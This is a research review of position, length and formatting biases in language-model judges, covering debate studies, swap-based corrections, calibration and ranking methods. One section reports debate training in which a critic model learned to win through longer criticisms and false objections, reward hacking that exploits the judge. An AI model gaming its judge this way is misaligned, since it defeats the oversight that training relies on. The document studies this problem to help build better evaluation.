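People seemed to prefer the first speaker, but the AI judges didn't. In the four debates without added tricks, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the six AI judges chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts. With so few verdicts, the AI judges' lean could be due to chance. Still, both groups read the same debates, so the result for people shouldn't be applied to AI judges without a separate test.

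A better experiment would show every story in both orders. The researchers could probably have done this without writing new debates by swapping the two speeches in each stage, because each rebuttal answered a fixed outline of the opponent's case, not the opponent's actual words. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of an unanswered last word, because side B spoke last but its final speech didn't respond to side A's.

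### Rhetorical tricks and length

Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether persuasive tricks could shift people's verdicts. They rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to keep returning to one early fact, use a logical fallacy, use technical jargon, or argue at greater length. They gave the trick sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to its opponent, to distinguish persuasion from accuracy.

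On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points. This comparison is more reliable than the one for speaking order because the researchers tried the tricks on both sides of every story.

Greater length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points. But only 72 people judged those debates, and the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to about 22 points, so the result isn't statistically significant, though it doesn't rule out an effect. The longer speeches also included an extra reason and extra facts from the story, which a sensible judge might take into account, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

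The average of 8.6 points also reflects tricks that the researchers had selected for success. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of the six AI judges towards the side with the trick and moved none the other way. If a debate failed this test, they generated another version. The same tricks might therefore work less well without this selection, though a model trained to win debates might discover more effective ones.

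People may have been easy to sway because they had little information to judge by. They were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified which side had used the trick, and they sided with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the trick may have protected them. But they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so people who had already disagreed with a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

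### Whether debate helps weak judges

A judge biased by order and length may still get enough information from a debate to choose better than it would alone. The judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment clearly did, but it couldn't read the story, so almost any accurate quotation would have helped.

The DeepMind study also tested questions where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Debate still led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. But compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate improved accuracy slightly at best, and reduced it when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

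Two studies from 2026 also had mixed results with AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They used simultaneous debates because the second speaker had been successful in their earlier study. They also swapped the speeches to balance the order and asked for no more than 100 words per speech.

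People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Consultancy brought no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Balancing the order and limiting the length therefore didn't ensure that debate would help a weak AI judge.

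Some judges were wrong more often after the debates. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs about the topics, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. With the same kind of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Each judge had read arguments for both sides, so they evidently used them differently.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation. In its debates, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, says whether it is correct. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of them, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions,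 and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

When the proposer and critic have fixed roles, researchers can't swap their speeches, because a criticism makes no sense before the solution it criticises. A judge that favoured later text might therefore give the critic too much credit. But in the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same. A judge that believed every late objection would probably have rejected more correct solutions too.

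The study also found that a single criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If this holds for other tasks, developers could use shorter debates, which would cost less and give debaters fewer chances to win just by saying more. The study tested five pairings on problems with checkable answers, so longer exchanges might still be useful on questions of judgement.

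### What debaters learn when winning is the reward

The models in all these experiments debated without being trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training adds a further risk, because a debater rewarded for winning can learn to exploit whatever the judge overvalues. Even a small bias can then have a large effect, as it can when a reward model prefers long answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to play two roles on mathematics problems, writing a solution as Alice and criticising that solution as Bob. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that judged her answer correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge didn't change during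 training.

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and soon won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text. Bob also had the last word in this format, which may have helped, but they didn't test that separately.

They then penalised Bob for exceeding a word limit, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. With these limits, debate worked better than ordinary training, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. Under ordinary training, the judge's scores kept rising while Alice's accuracy eventually fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Under debate, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between ordinary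 training and training on correct answers.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because on questions without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy will start to fall and so can't stop training before then.

When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, training went wrong sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's criticism compensated for this. The extra speech gave the judge more information and took the last word away from Bob, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. A useful follow-up would give Bob another reply, to see whether the benefit remains when he speaks last.

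A similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues had less success. According to Kenton and colleagues, it found that training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with false objections. The two studies used different models and problems, and Wells and colleagues' models could already solve most of their problems before training.

So debaters can learn to exploit a judge, and Kenton and colleagues think they probably will unless the rules prevent it. Word limits prevented the most obvious exploit in their experiment, but a critic with 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake to the judge.

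## Does judging every pair in both orders solve the problem?

The most common remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and combine the verdicts. This can cancel a preference for a position, but it has no effect on a preference for a quality of the answer itself, such as length. The result also depends on what the developer does when the two verdicts disagree.

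### The algebra of a swap

If a Bradley–Terry model gives the answer shown first a bonus b, and the better answer leads in quality by d, then the log-odds that the better answer wins are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. Their average is d, however large the bonus is.

If d is 0.5 and b is 0.8, the log-odds are 1.3 and −0.3, so the better answer wins 79% of the time from first place and 43% from second. The two log-odds average 0.5, which corresponds to 62%, the rate at which an unbiased judge would choose the better answer.

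Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 61%. That error is harmless, but it grows with the bonus. The table keeps the same quality gap of 0.5 and uses the position biases that *BayesJudge* reports for three judges. The bonuses are negative because all three judges favoured the second answer.

| Judge | Bonus for first place | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average (correct: 62.2%) |
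|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 57% | 67% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 35% | 84% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% | 99% | 50.5% |

The averaged probability always favours the better answer, but only slightly if the judge is strongly biased. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these averages also generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose A leads B by 2 points, B leads C by 2, and the position bonus is also 2. Converting the averaged probabilities back to log-odds gives leads of 1.05 for A over B and for B over C, but 2.74 for A over C. To fit the model, A's lead over C would have to be 2.10, the sum of the other two.

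Most judges return only a verdict. A judge that always gives its more likely verdict would choose the first answer both times in the opening example, and the developer would record a tie. Such a judge picks the same winner in both orders only if the quality gap is larger than the bonus. This can produce odd rankings. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then with a bonus of 0.8, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

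Graded verdicts keep more information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores them from +2, when the first response is much better, to −2, when the second is much better. Half the difference between the scores in the two orders measures the preference for a candidate, and half their sum measures the preference for a position. The method is less accurate near the ends of the scale. Suppose a candidate is better by two points and being shown first adds one more. The score should be 3 when the candidate is shown first, but it can't exceed 2. The score is −1 when the candidate is shown second, so the method estimates a lead of 1.5 and a position bonus of 0.5, both too small.

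### Four rules for disagreement

Suppose 1,000 pairs all have the same gap and bonus as the opening example, and the judge's verdicts vary at random with the probabilities given there. The judge will choose the better answer in both orders on about 334 pairs and the worse answer in both orders on about 123. On the other 543 or so, its two verdicts will disagree.

| Rule | Win rate of the better answers | Cost |
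|---|---|---|
| Call a tie, worth half a win to each side | 61% | Two calls per pair |
| Drop the pair | 73% | Two calls per pair, and over half the pairs lost |
| Average the log-odds | 62% | Two calls per pair, and the judge must reveal its probabilities |
| Ask again in both orders until the verdicts agree | 73% | About 4.4 calls per pair |

Dropping the pairs where the two verdicts disagree removes the bonus b but doubles the quality gap d, because the log-odds of two agreeing verdicts are (d + b) + (d − b), or 2d. The 73% is a fair estimate of how often the remaining verdicts are right, but it exaggerates the lead if it is read as a win rate.

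In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) saw similar stretching when 20 models judged one another's advice on personal conflicts. Their main results counted a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. When they dropped those verdicts instead, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models grew from 54 to 81 points, but the share of model pairs they could confidently tell apart rose by only about one percentage point. Dropping verdicts also gave more weight to the more consistent judges. Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 75% of pairs and Qwen1.5-32B on 24%, so Opus kept about three times as many votes.

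Whether a tie is the right label depends on the pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most inconsistency, and that even a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on them. If so, a tie is a reasonable label for those pairs. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also found ties where the difference was large. Four models compared passages retrieved for search queries, and between 24% and 45% of their comparisons became ties after the swap. In nearly a third of cases, they treated an unacceptable passage as equal to the best one. Excluding ties, every judge was at least 85% accurate, so reporting only that figure would hide the main failure.

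Asking again in the same order seldom helps, so repeated calls are more useful when they cover both orders. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 80 prompts ten times in each order. All ten verdicts matched on 76% to 93% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the order. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges on edited images in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*. Repeating a query reversed 1.0% to 10.5% of verdicts, while swapping the images reversed up to 60.9%.

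*TrustJudge* (2025) proposes breaking ambiguous ties using the probabilities the judge gives to a win, a tie and a loss. This is close to averaging log-odds, and both methods need access to the judge's probabilities.

### Repeating only the difficult pairs

Vardasbi and colleagues at Spotify designed a method that makes extra calls only when the judge's verdicts on a pair differ between the two orders. The judge then sees both orders again, and this continues until one answer has a majority or the judge has seen each order 12 times.

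The method relies on a pattern in their data. At least one order produced the same verdict all 12 times for all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. A likely explanation, based on the algebra, is that quality and position favour the same answer when the better answer is in the favoured position, so the verdict rarely changes. In the other order they conflict, and the verdict may vary between repeats. One different verdict in that order is then enough to give the stable order's winner a lasting majority.

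The team compared early stopping with making all 24 calls for every pair, on search results and four sets of preferred and rejected answers. Early stopping matched the accuracy of the 24-call verdicts with 81% fewer calls, and was clearly more accurate than a single swap. However, few developers would otherwise make 24 calls. Early stopping averaged 4.6 calls per pair, more than twice as many as a single swap, and the most biased model needed 9.4 on the preferred and rejected answers.

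If the judge consistently prefers one answer in one order and the other answer when the order is reversed, the pair uses all 24 calls and still ends in a tie. A second version of the method is meant to detect such pairs early by using the judge's stated confidence to estimate how close the two answers are. Vardasbi and colleagues report an average reduction of 87%, to about three calls per pair.

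That saving is doubtful. The method first makes 24 calls per pair on a tenth of the pairs to learn how confidence relates to closeness. The paper states that its averages include these calls. With at least two calls on each remaining pair, the average would be at least 4.2, but five of the six published averages are below 3. If those figures leave out the learning stage, the true average is about 5.1, slightly worse than the simpler method. On a much larger job, the initial calls would matter less.

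### Random order instead of a swap

Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments and still removes the average lean toward one position, as random ordering does with training labels. In the opening example, the better answers would win 61% of comparisons, the same as when each pair is judged in both orders and disagreements count as ties. But the developer wouldn't know which verdicts depended on the order.

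For the same number of calls, judging each pair once in random order can give a more precise win rate than judging each pair in both orders. Suppose two models are equally good, and swapping the order changes the judge's verdict on 40% of pairs. On 1,000 pairs, one verdict each in random order gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, and judging both orders reduces it to 2.4. But judging both orders takes 2,000 calls, and using those calls on 2,000 different pairs in random order would reduce the margin to 2.2. With a fixed number of calls and plenty of pairs, judging both orders gives the smaller margin only if swapping changes the verdict on more than half of the pairs. When the test set is fixed, as in most benchmarks, adding the second order either helps or does no harm.

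Randomising the order was a sensible choice in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). Its judges ranked five models' answers to each question, and only the overall ranking mattered. Over 15,000 rankings, the answer in a given position came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% for a judge without position bias. The researchers then randomised the order separately for every call.

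A developer can also measure the bonus without showing any pair twice. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels all the quality scores and leaves three times the bonus. Cai and colleagues prove that such loops are enough to separate the bonus from quality if the bonus is constant. But if a developer compares several new models only with one baseline, and always lists the baseline second, there are no loops, and the bonus can't be distinguished from better quality in the new models.

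### When the bonus varies between pairs

Subtracting one estimated bonus from all of a judge's verdicts works badly if the bonus varies from pair to pair. Suppose it is +0.8 on half the pairs and −0.8 on the other half. The average is zero, so the correction changes nothing, although order still decides every pair with a gap below 0.8. Some models that Vardasbi and colleagues tested came close to this pattern.

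Judging both orders handles this variation, because each pair's own bonus cancels. It fails if the bonus depends on which answer comes first. Suppose two answers are equally good, but A gains 0.8 from coming first and B gains only 0.2, perhaps because A has a striking opening. A's log-odds are 0.8 in one order and −0.2 in the other. Their average is 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for A, even though the answers are equally good. More calls won't help, because a real quality lead of 0.3 with a constant bonus of 0.5 would give the same log-odds in both orders.

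### Biases that survive the swap

A preference for length or formatting has the same effect in both orders. Suppose an answer is worse by 0.5 but gains 1.5 from its length. With the usual position bonus of 0.8, its log-odds are 1.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The judge will probably choose it each time, and the swap will make a wrong verdict look reliable. The same happens if the judge overlooks a factual mistake in both orders.

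Zhao and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent verdicts weakened the link between a model's score and the average length of its answers, but most of the change came from a few models that wrote much less than the suggested 250 words. The share of variation in scores explained by length fell from 0.54 to 0.35 across all models, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 among those averaging over 200 words.

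### Measured gains in essay scoring

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tested whether judging each pair in both orders makes the final scores more accurate. Five models compared pairs of student essays, and a small network turned 5,000 comparisons into a score for each essay. The corrected version kept a verdict only if it was the same in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie. The uncorrected version apparently used one verdict per pair. Because the researchers drew the pairs in random order, the experiment in effect compares using both orders with randomising the order.

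The table gives the results for TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English. The scores measure agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
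| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |

The correction helped the least consistent judges most and slightly lowered the scores of the two GPT models. On ASAP, the other set of essays, no judge gained more than 0.009, even though Mistral-7B changed 42.8% of its verdicts. Averaging over thousands of comparisons had probably removed most of the harm already. Choosing a better judge mattered more, since GPT-4o-mini without the correction scored 0.128 higher on TOEFL11 than Mistral-7B with it.

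The corrected version also made twice as many calls. Shibata and Miyamura found that accuracy rose with the number of comparisons, so a fairer test would have given the uncorrected version 10,000 different pairs.

The extra calls are often affordable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 19,500 judgments covering both orders at under $7 with an inexpensive model, so the extra calls cost less than $3.50. But judging both orders doesn't always produce a winner. When one model had written all the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders on 25% of pairs, and GPT-5-Chat's on 44%. Developers face such pairs when they sample several answers from a model and train it on the best.

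### Choosing a method and reporting the result

Judging both orders is enough when position is the main concern and the developer can accept ties on close pairs. Randomizing the order is enough for an average over many pairs, such as a leaderboard score. When individual verdicts matter, as with training labels or a decision about one unsafe answer, the developer should use both orders and follow up disagreements with repeated calls or human review. With any of these methods, the developer still needs to test separately for length and formatting bias.

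A developer who reports a corrected win rate should also report how often the judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped, how often it changes when the same order is repeated, and how they handled disagreements. If they dropped the pairs with disagreements, they should also give the win rate with those pairs counted as ties.

The number of flips towards each position is also worth publishing. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the documentation of a tool for comparing pieces of writing, gives results for all 190 pairs of 20 samples. With one prompt and reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each consistent on 88.4% of pairs, so each flipped on 22. Their first-pick rates were 51.6% and 44.2%. If every verdict was valid, these rates imply that 14 of Haiku's flips favoured the first sample and 8 the second, and that all 22 of Opus's favoured the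 second.

The tool's original significance test treated all 380 verdicts as independent and gave Opus a p-value of 0.027, which is only moderate evidence of a lean. The current version compares just the flips in each direction, and a split of 22 to 0 is much stronger evidence. The documentation warns that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that a judge is unbiased.

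## Do prompts, calibration or training remove the bias?

Judging both orders reveals position bias but leaves the judge as biased as before. Better prompts, calibration and training are meant to correct the judge or its output. Changing the prompt takes the least effort, calibration takes somewhat more, and training takes the most. Tests of these remedies should measure accuracy as well as consistency, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict after a swap even when that answer was worse.

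### Telling the judge to ignore order

The judge in the etiquette example had instructions to ignore the order of the answers, but its verdict still changed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such instructions in *CalibraEval*. They told six judges, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o, to avoid position bias, ignore length and favour no option label. They swapped positions and labels and measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

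The instruction lowered average agreement for five of the six judges. Agreement fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for Qwen-14B and from 0.41 to 0.35 for ChatGPT, but barely changed for GPT-4o.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tried more elaborate prompts on five judges. In one, they told the judge to pay equal attention to every option and "shuffle the order mentally if needed". In another, they asked it to check its own reasoning for bias, and in a third they gave it five worked examples of unbiased judging. The table shows average accuracy on a set of preference pairs and on chemistry questions with ten options.

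| Prompt | Pairs: right answer first | Pairs: right answer second | Chemistry: right answer first | Chemistry: right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra prompt | 70% | 74% | 50% | 42% |
| Instruction about bias | 68% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| Self-check | 69% | 78% | 52% | 42% |
| Worked examples | 65% | 69% | 45% | 41% |

A prompt that removed position bias would make the two figures for each task equal. The instruction and the self-check both widened the gap slightly. The worked examples halved it on chemistry, but mainly by making the judges worse when the right answer came first. (The paper's text reports a 6-point gain from the examples on pairs with the right answer first, where its table has a 5-point loss.)

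The same instruction helped much more against a different bias. When the researchers added a false claim that most people preferred the wrong answer, the instruction raised accuracy on the preference pairs from 47% to 66%. A judge can find and disregard a sentence about popular opinion, but it can't do the same with order, which affects how it reads the whole prompt.

### Reasoning before the verdict

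Asking the judge to reason first has more effect. Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in each pair and compared Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning mode on and off.

| Type of pair | Consistency, off → on | Accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% → 95.3% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 72.8% → 80.0% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% → 93.4% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 76.4% → 96.4% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

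Average consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, but this took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. The gain was largest on reasoning problems, where a judge that thinks longer can work out which answer is correct. It then guesses less, so the order of the answers is less likely to decide its verdict.

On safety pairs, a rubric improved accuracy more than reasoning did, raising the same model from 84.2% to 95.3% with about a quarter more computation. Jayarao and colleagues' rubrics defined a proper refusal and listed common failures, including refusing harmless requests, so the judge had a policy to apply. The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with the rubric (44.0%) than without it (47.8%).

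Reasoning models can still favour one position. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate when the right answer came second on all four sets of preference pairs, by 3 to 25 percentage points. They conclude that reasoning models prefer later options. Yet DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without built-in reasoning, favoured the second position more strongly, by 20 to 54 points. On one set, Llama 3.3 70B was 25 points more accurate when the right answer came first, while a reasoning model based on it was 11 points more accurate when the right answer came second.

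These results are compatible with the gain in consistency that Jayarao and colleagues found. A judge can change fewer verdicts after a swap and still favour the later answer when order does affect its verdict. DeepSeek-R1 was usually right on the chemistry questions, and order barely changed its accuracy, which was 92% with the right option first and 91% with it last. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 57% with the right option first and 37% with it last.

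Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on long reasoning followed by an answer treat later text as the conclusion. To test this, they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models chose the second answer more often. DeepSeek-V3 reacted similarly, so the tendency may come from training data that the DeepSeek models share rather than from reasoning itself.

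When two texts are almost equally good, there is also little difference in quality to find by reasoning. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate of any judge on LechMazur's near-identical stories.

### Soumik's comparison of nine strategies

Soumik compared nine strategies on the five judges from the padding and markdown tests: a plain prompt, judging in both orders, a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, two ways of combining several verdicts, and two combinations of the other methods. The main results cover five of the nine. The last column of the tables below combines the rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders. Whenever a method used both orders, Soumik recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

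The first table gives agreement with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
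| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The full combination gained 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remain significant after correction for 20 statistical comparisons. Llama's gain of 4.5 points does not, and no strategy made a significant difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 400 comparisons, the test could miss real effects smaller than about 4 or 5 points.

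Soumik reports in some places that three gains survive the correction and in others that only two do. The doubtful one is Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning alone. It survives in the regression analysis (p = 0.0009) but not in the simpler paired test (p = 0.004).

In Soumik's headline result, Gemini 2.5 Flash with all three methods did best. Its lead of 1.5 points over Claude with the same methods is well within the margin of error, but it cost only about a fifteenth as much.

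The picture changes on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
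| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Here the full combination made three of the five judges less accurate, and judging both orders lowered all five judges' scores. Reasoning alone was the safest choice, though only Claude's gain was significant.

Ties explain much of the difference between the two tables. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude did so on only 3% or 4%. Judging both orders raised the judges' share to between 13% and 21%, so they matched more of the human ties. LLMBar counts every tie as a mistake, whereas a single verdict decided by order would be right about half the time. GPT-4o's fall of 11 points is therefore what we would expect if order decided about 22% of its verdicts. Its judgement was no worse than before, and a developer could use the ties to find pairs to check.

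Claude's gain on MT-Bench also seems to have more to do with ties than with position bias. With the plain prompt, Claude called 98 ties when it judged a single order and 131 when it judged both, an increase of 33. With the reasoning prompt, it called 14 ties in a single order and 50 under the full combination, an increase of 36. The reasoning prompt therefore made Claude much more willing to name a winner, but apparently no less sensitive to order. Soumik instead attributes the lower number of ties under the full combination to more consistent verdicts.

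This comparison is rough because the full combination included the rubric, while the 14 ties came from reasoning alone. Llama and both Gemini models also appear to give slightly more order-dependent verdicts by the same subtraction, and GPT-4o appears to give fewer.

None of the strategies reliably reduced the preference for length. The full combination increased the net preference for longer answers in four of the five judges and reduced it only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.40 to 0.32. Reasoning weakened the preference for markdown, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

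### Correcting the judge's probabilities

The 2023 paper *Split and Merge* introduced PORTIA, an early method that rearranges the answers instead of changing the instructions. It cuts both answers into parts, matches parts with similar content and shows the judge each matching pair together, so the judge doesn't have to read one whole answer before starting the other. One part of each pair still comes first, so PORTIA can weaken the effect of order but can't remove it.

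CalibraEval leaves the answers alone and corrects the judge's probabilities. It needs no human labels, because it learns the correction from the judge's own inconsistencies. For each pair, the judge gives a probability for the label A in three versions of the prompt:

- s₀ is the probability in the original prompt, where A comes first.
- s₁ is the probability when the two answers keep their labels but B comes first.
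- s₂ is the probability when A comes first again but the two answers have exchanged labels.

An unbiased judge would have s₀ = s₁, because A is the same answer in both. It would also have s₀ + s₂ = 1, because A now names the other answer. CalibraEval looks for a function g that brings the judge's probabilities as close as possible to these two conditions. It minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

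[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².

The first two terms penalise inconsistency. Without the third, the function could turn every probability into 50%, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. The third term rewards the function for keeping the two answers apart. The researchers set its weight, λ, to 0.5.

The function must also preserve order, so if one pair has a higher raw probability than another, its corrected probability can't be lower. This keeps the judge's ranking of pairs by how strongly they favour A and rules out many arbitrary corrections.

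Suppose a judge gives label A 80% in the original prompt and 60% after the two answers swap labels. It chooses label A both times, so it picks a different answer after the swap. If g turns 80% into 60% and 60% into 40%, the answer first labeled A gets 60% in both versions and wins both times.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. The table shows results for four judges on RewardBench.

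| Judge | Agreement between versions (kappa), before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.21 → 0.30 | 65.8% → 68.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.20 → 0.26 | 63.1% → 64.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.20 → 0.32 | 65.3% → 67.1% |
| Qwen-72B | 0.78 → 0.83 | 87.2% → 88.1% |

Consistency and accuracy both improved, but the three weaker judges remained very inconsistent, probably because the method applies one function to all pairs. This can correct a general preference for A, but two pairs with the same raw probability get the same correction even when order biases the judge towards A on one and towards B on the other. Using a better judge helped far more than calibration did. Qwen-72B without calibration was 20 points more accurate than ChatGPT with it.

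The same tests included a simpler method that replaces both answers with "N/A" to estimate the judge's preference for each label. The method lowered average consistency for all six judges. As with the tests on identical answers, a judge's behavior when there is nothing to compare poorly predicts its bias on real answers.

Once a developer has learned the function from a sample, each new pair needs only one call. But the method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it won't correct a preference for long answers that appears in every version of the prompt, because a judge with that preference already satisfies both conditions.

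### Correcting a ranking with some human comparisons

DIAL, by Cai and colleagues, corrects a ranking of models instead of individual verdicts. It fits the Bradley–Terry model with a position bonus. Each judge has its own bonus and its own quality score for every ranked model.

Comparisons can separate the position bonus from quality if they link all the models and include at least one loop in which the order effects don't cancel. Judging one pair in both orders creates such a loop. So does comparing any three models with one another, whatever the order within each pair, because three effects of equal size can't add up to zero.

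Some designs fail despite having many loops. If a developer compares every new model with every old one and always lists the new model first, the position effects cancel in every loop, so the bonus for being listed first looks like better quality in the new models.

Removing the position bonus leaves the judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. If a judge overrates markdown, models that write in markdown still get higher quality scores. DIAL therefore adds a limited number of human comparisons. It first works out the scores the judges have in common, then estimates how closely people's preferences follow them.

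This saves human labels because there is less to estimate. Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 independent score differences. The simplest version of DIAL estimates only one number, which measures how strongly people's choices follow the judges' shared scores. With n human comparisons, the expected error in predicting people's choices is about 19/(2n) for the human data alone and 1/(2n) for DIAL, provided people agree with the judges' shared ranking.

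If they don't, DIAL has an extra error Δ that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Its simplest version then beats human data alone only while nΔ is below 9. If Δ is 0.01, for instance, human data alone is better after about 900 comparisons.

The simplest version also can't change the order of the models, except in principle to reverse it entirely, because it only stretches or shrinks the judges' shared scores. An adaptive version uses the human comparisons to change the shared scores themselves. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

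Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts. When they kept the opposite order for only 5% of comparisons, a method that ignored order became worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable. On data from Chatbot Arena, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes even with few human comparisons. A ranking from human data alone needed about 800 comparisons to reliably give usable scores.

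DIAL's advantage over other ways of using human labels is less clear. The researchers gave an existing method, AtC, the same order-corrected scores, and its rank correlation with people came within 0.013 of DIAL's. With 3,200 human comparisons, AtC did slightly better than DIAL.

DIAL also assumes that a judge's position bonus is constant, but there is evidence that it varies between pairs. DIAL only ranks models, so developers can't use it to determine which of two particular answers is better.

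### Training the judge on both orders

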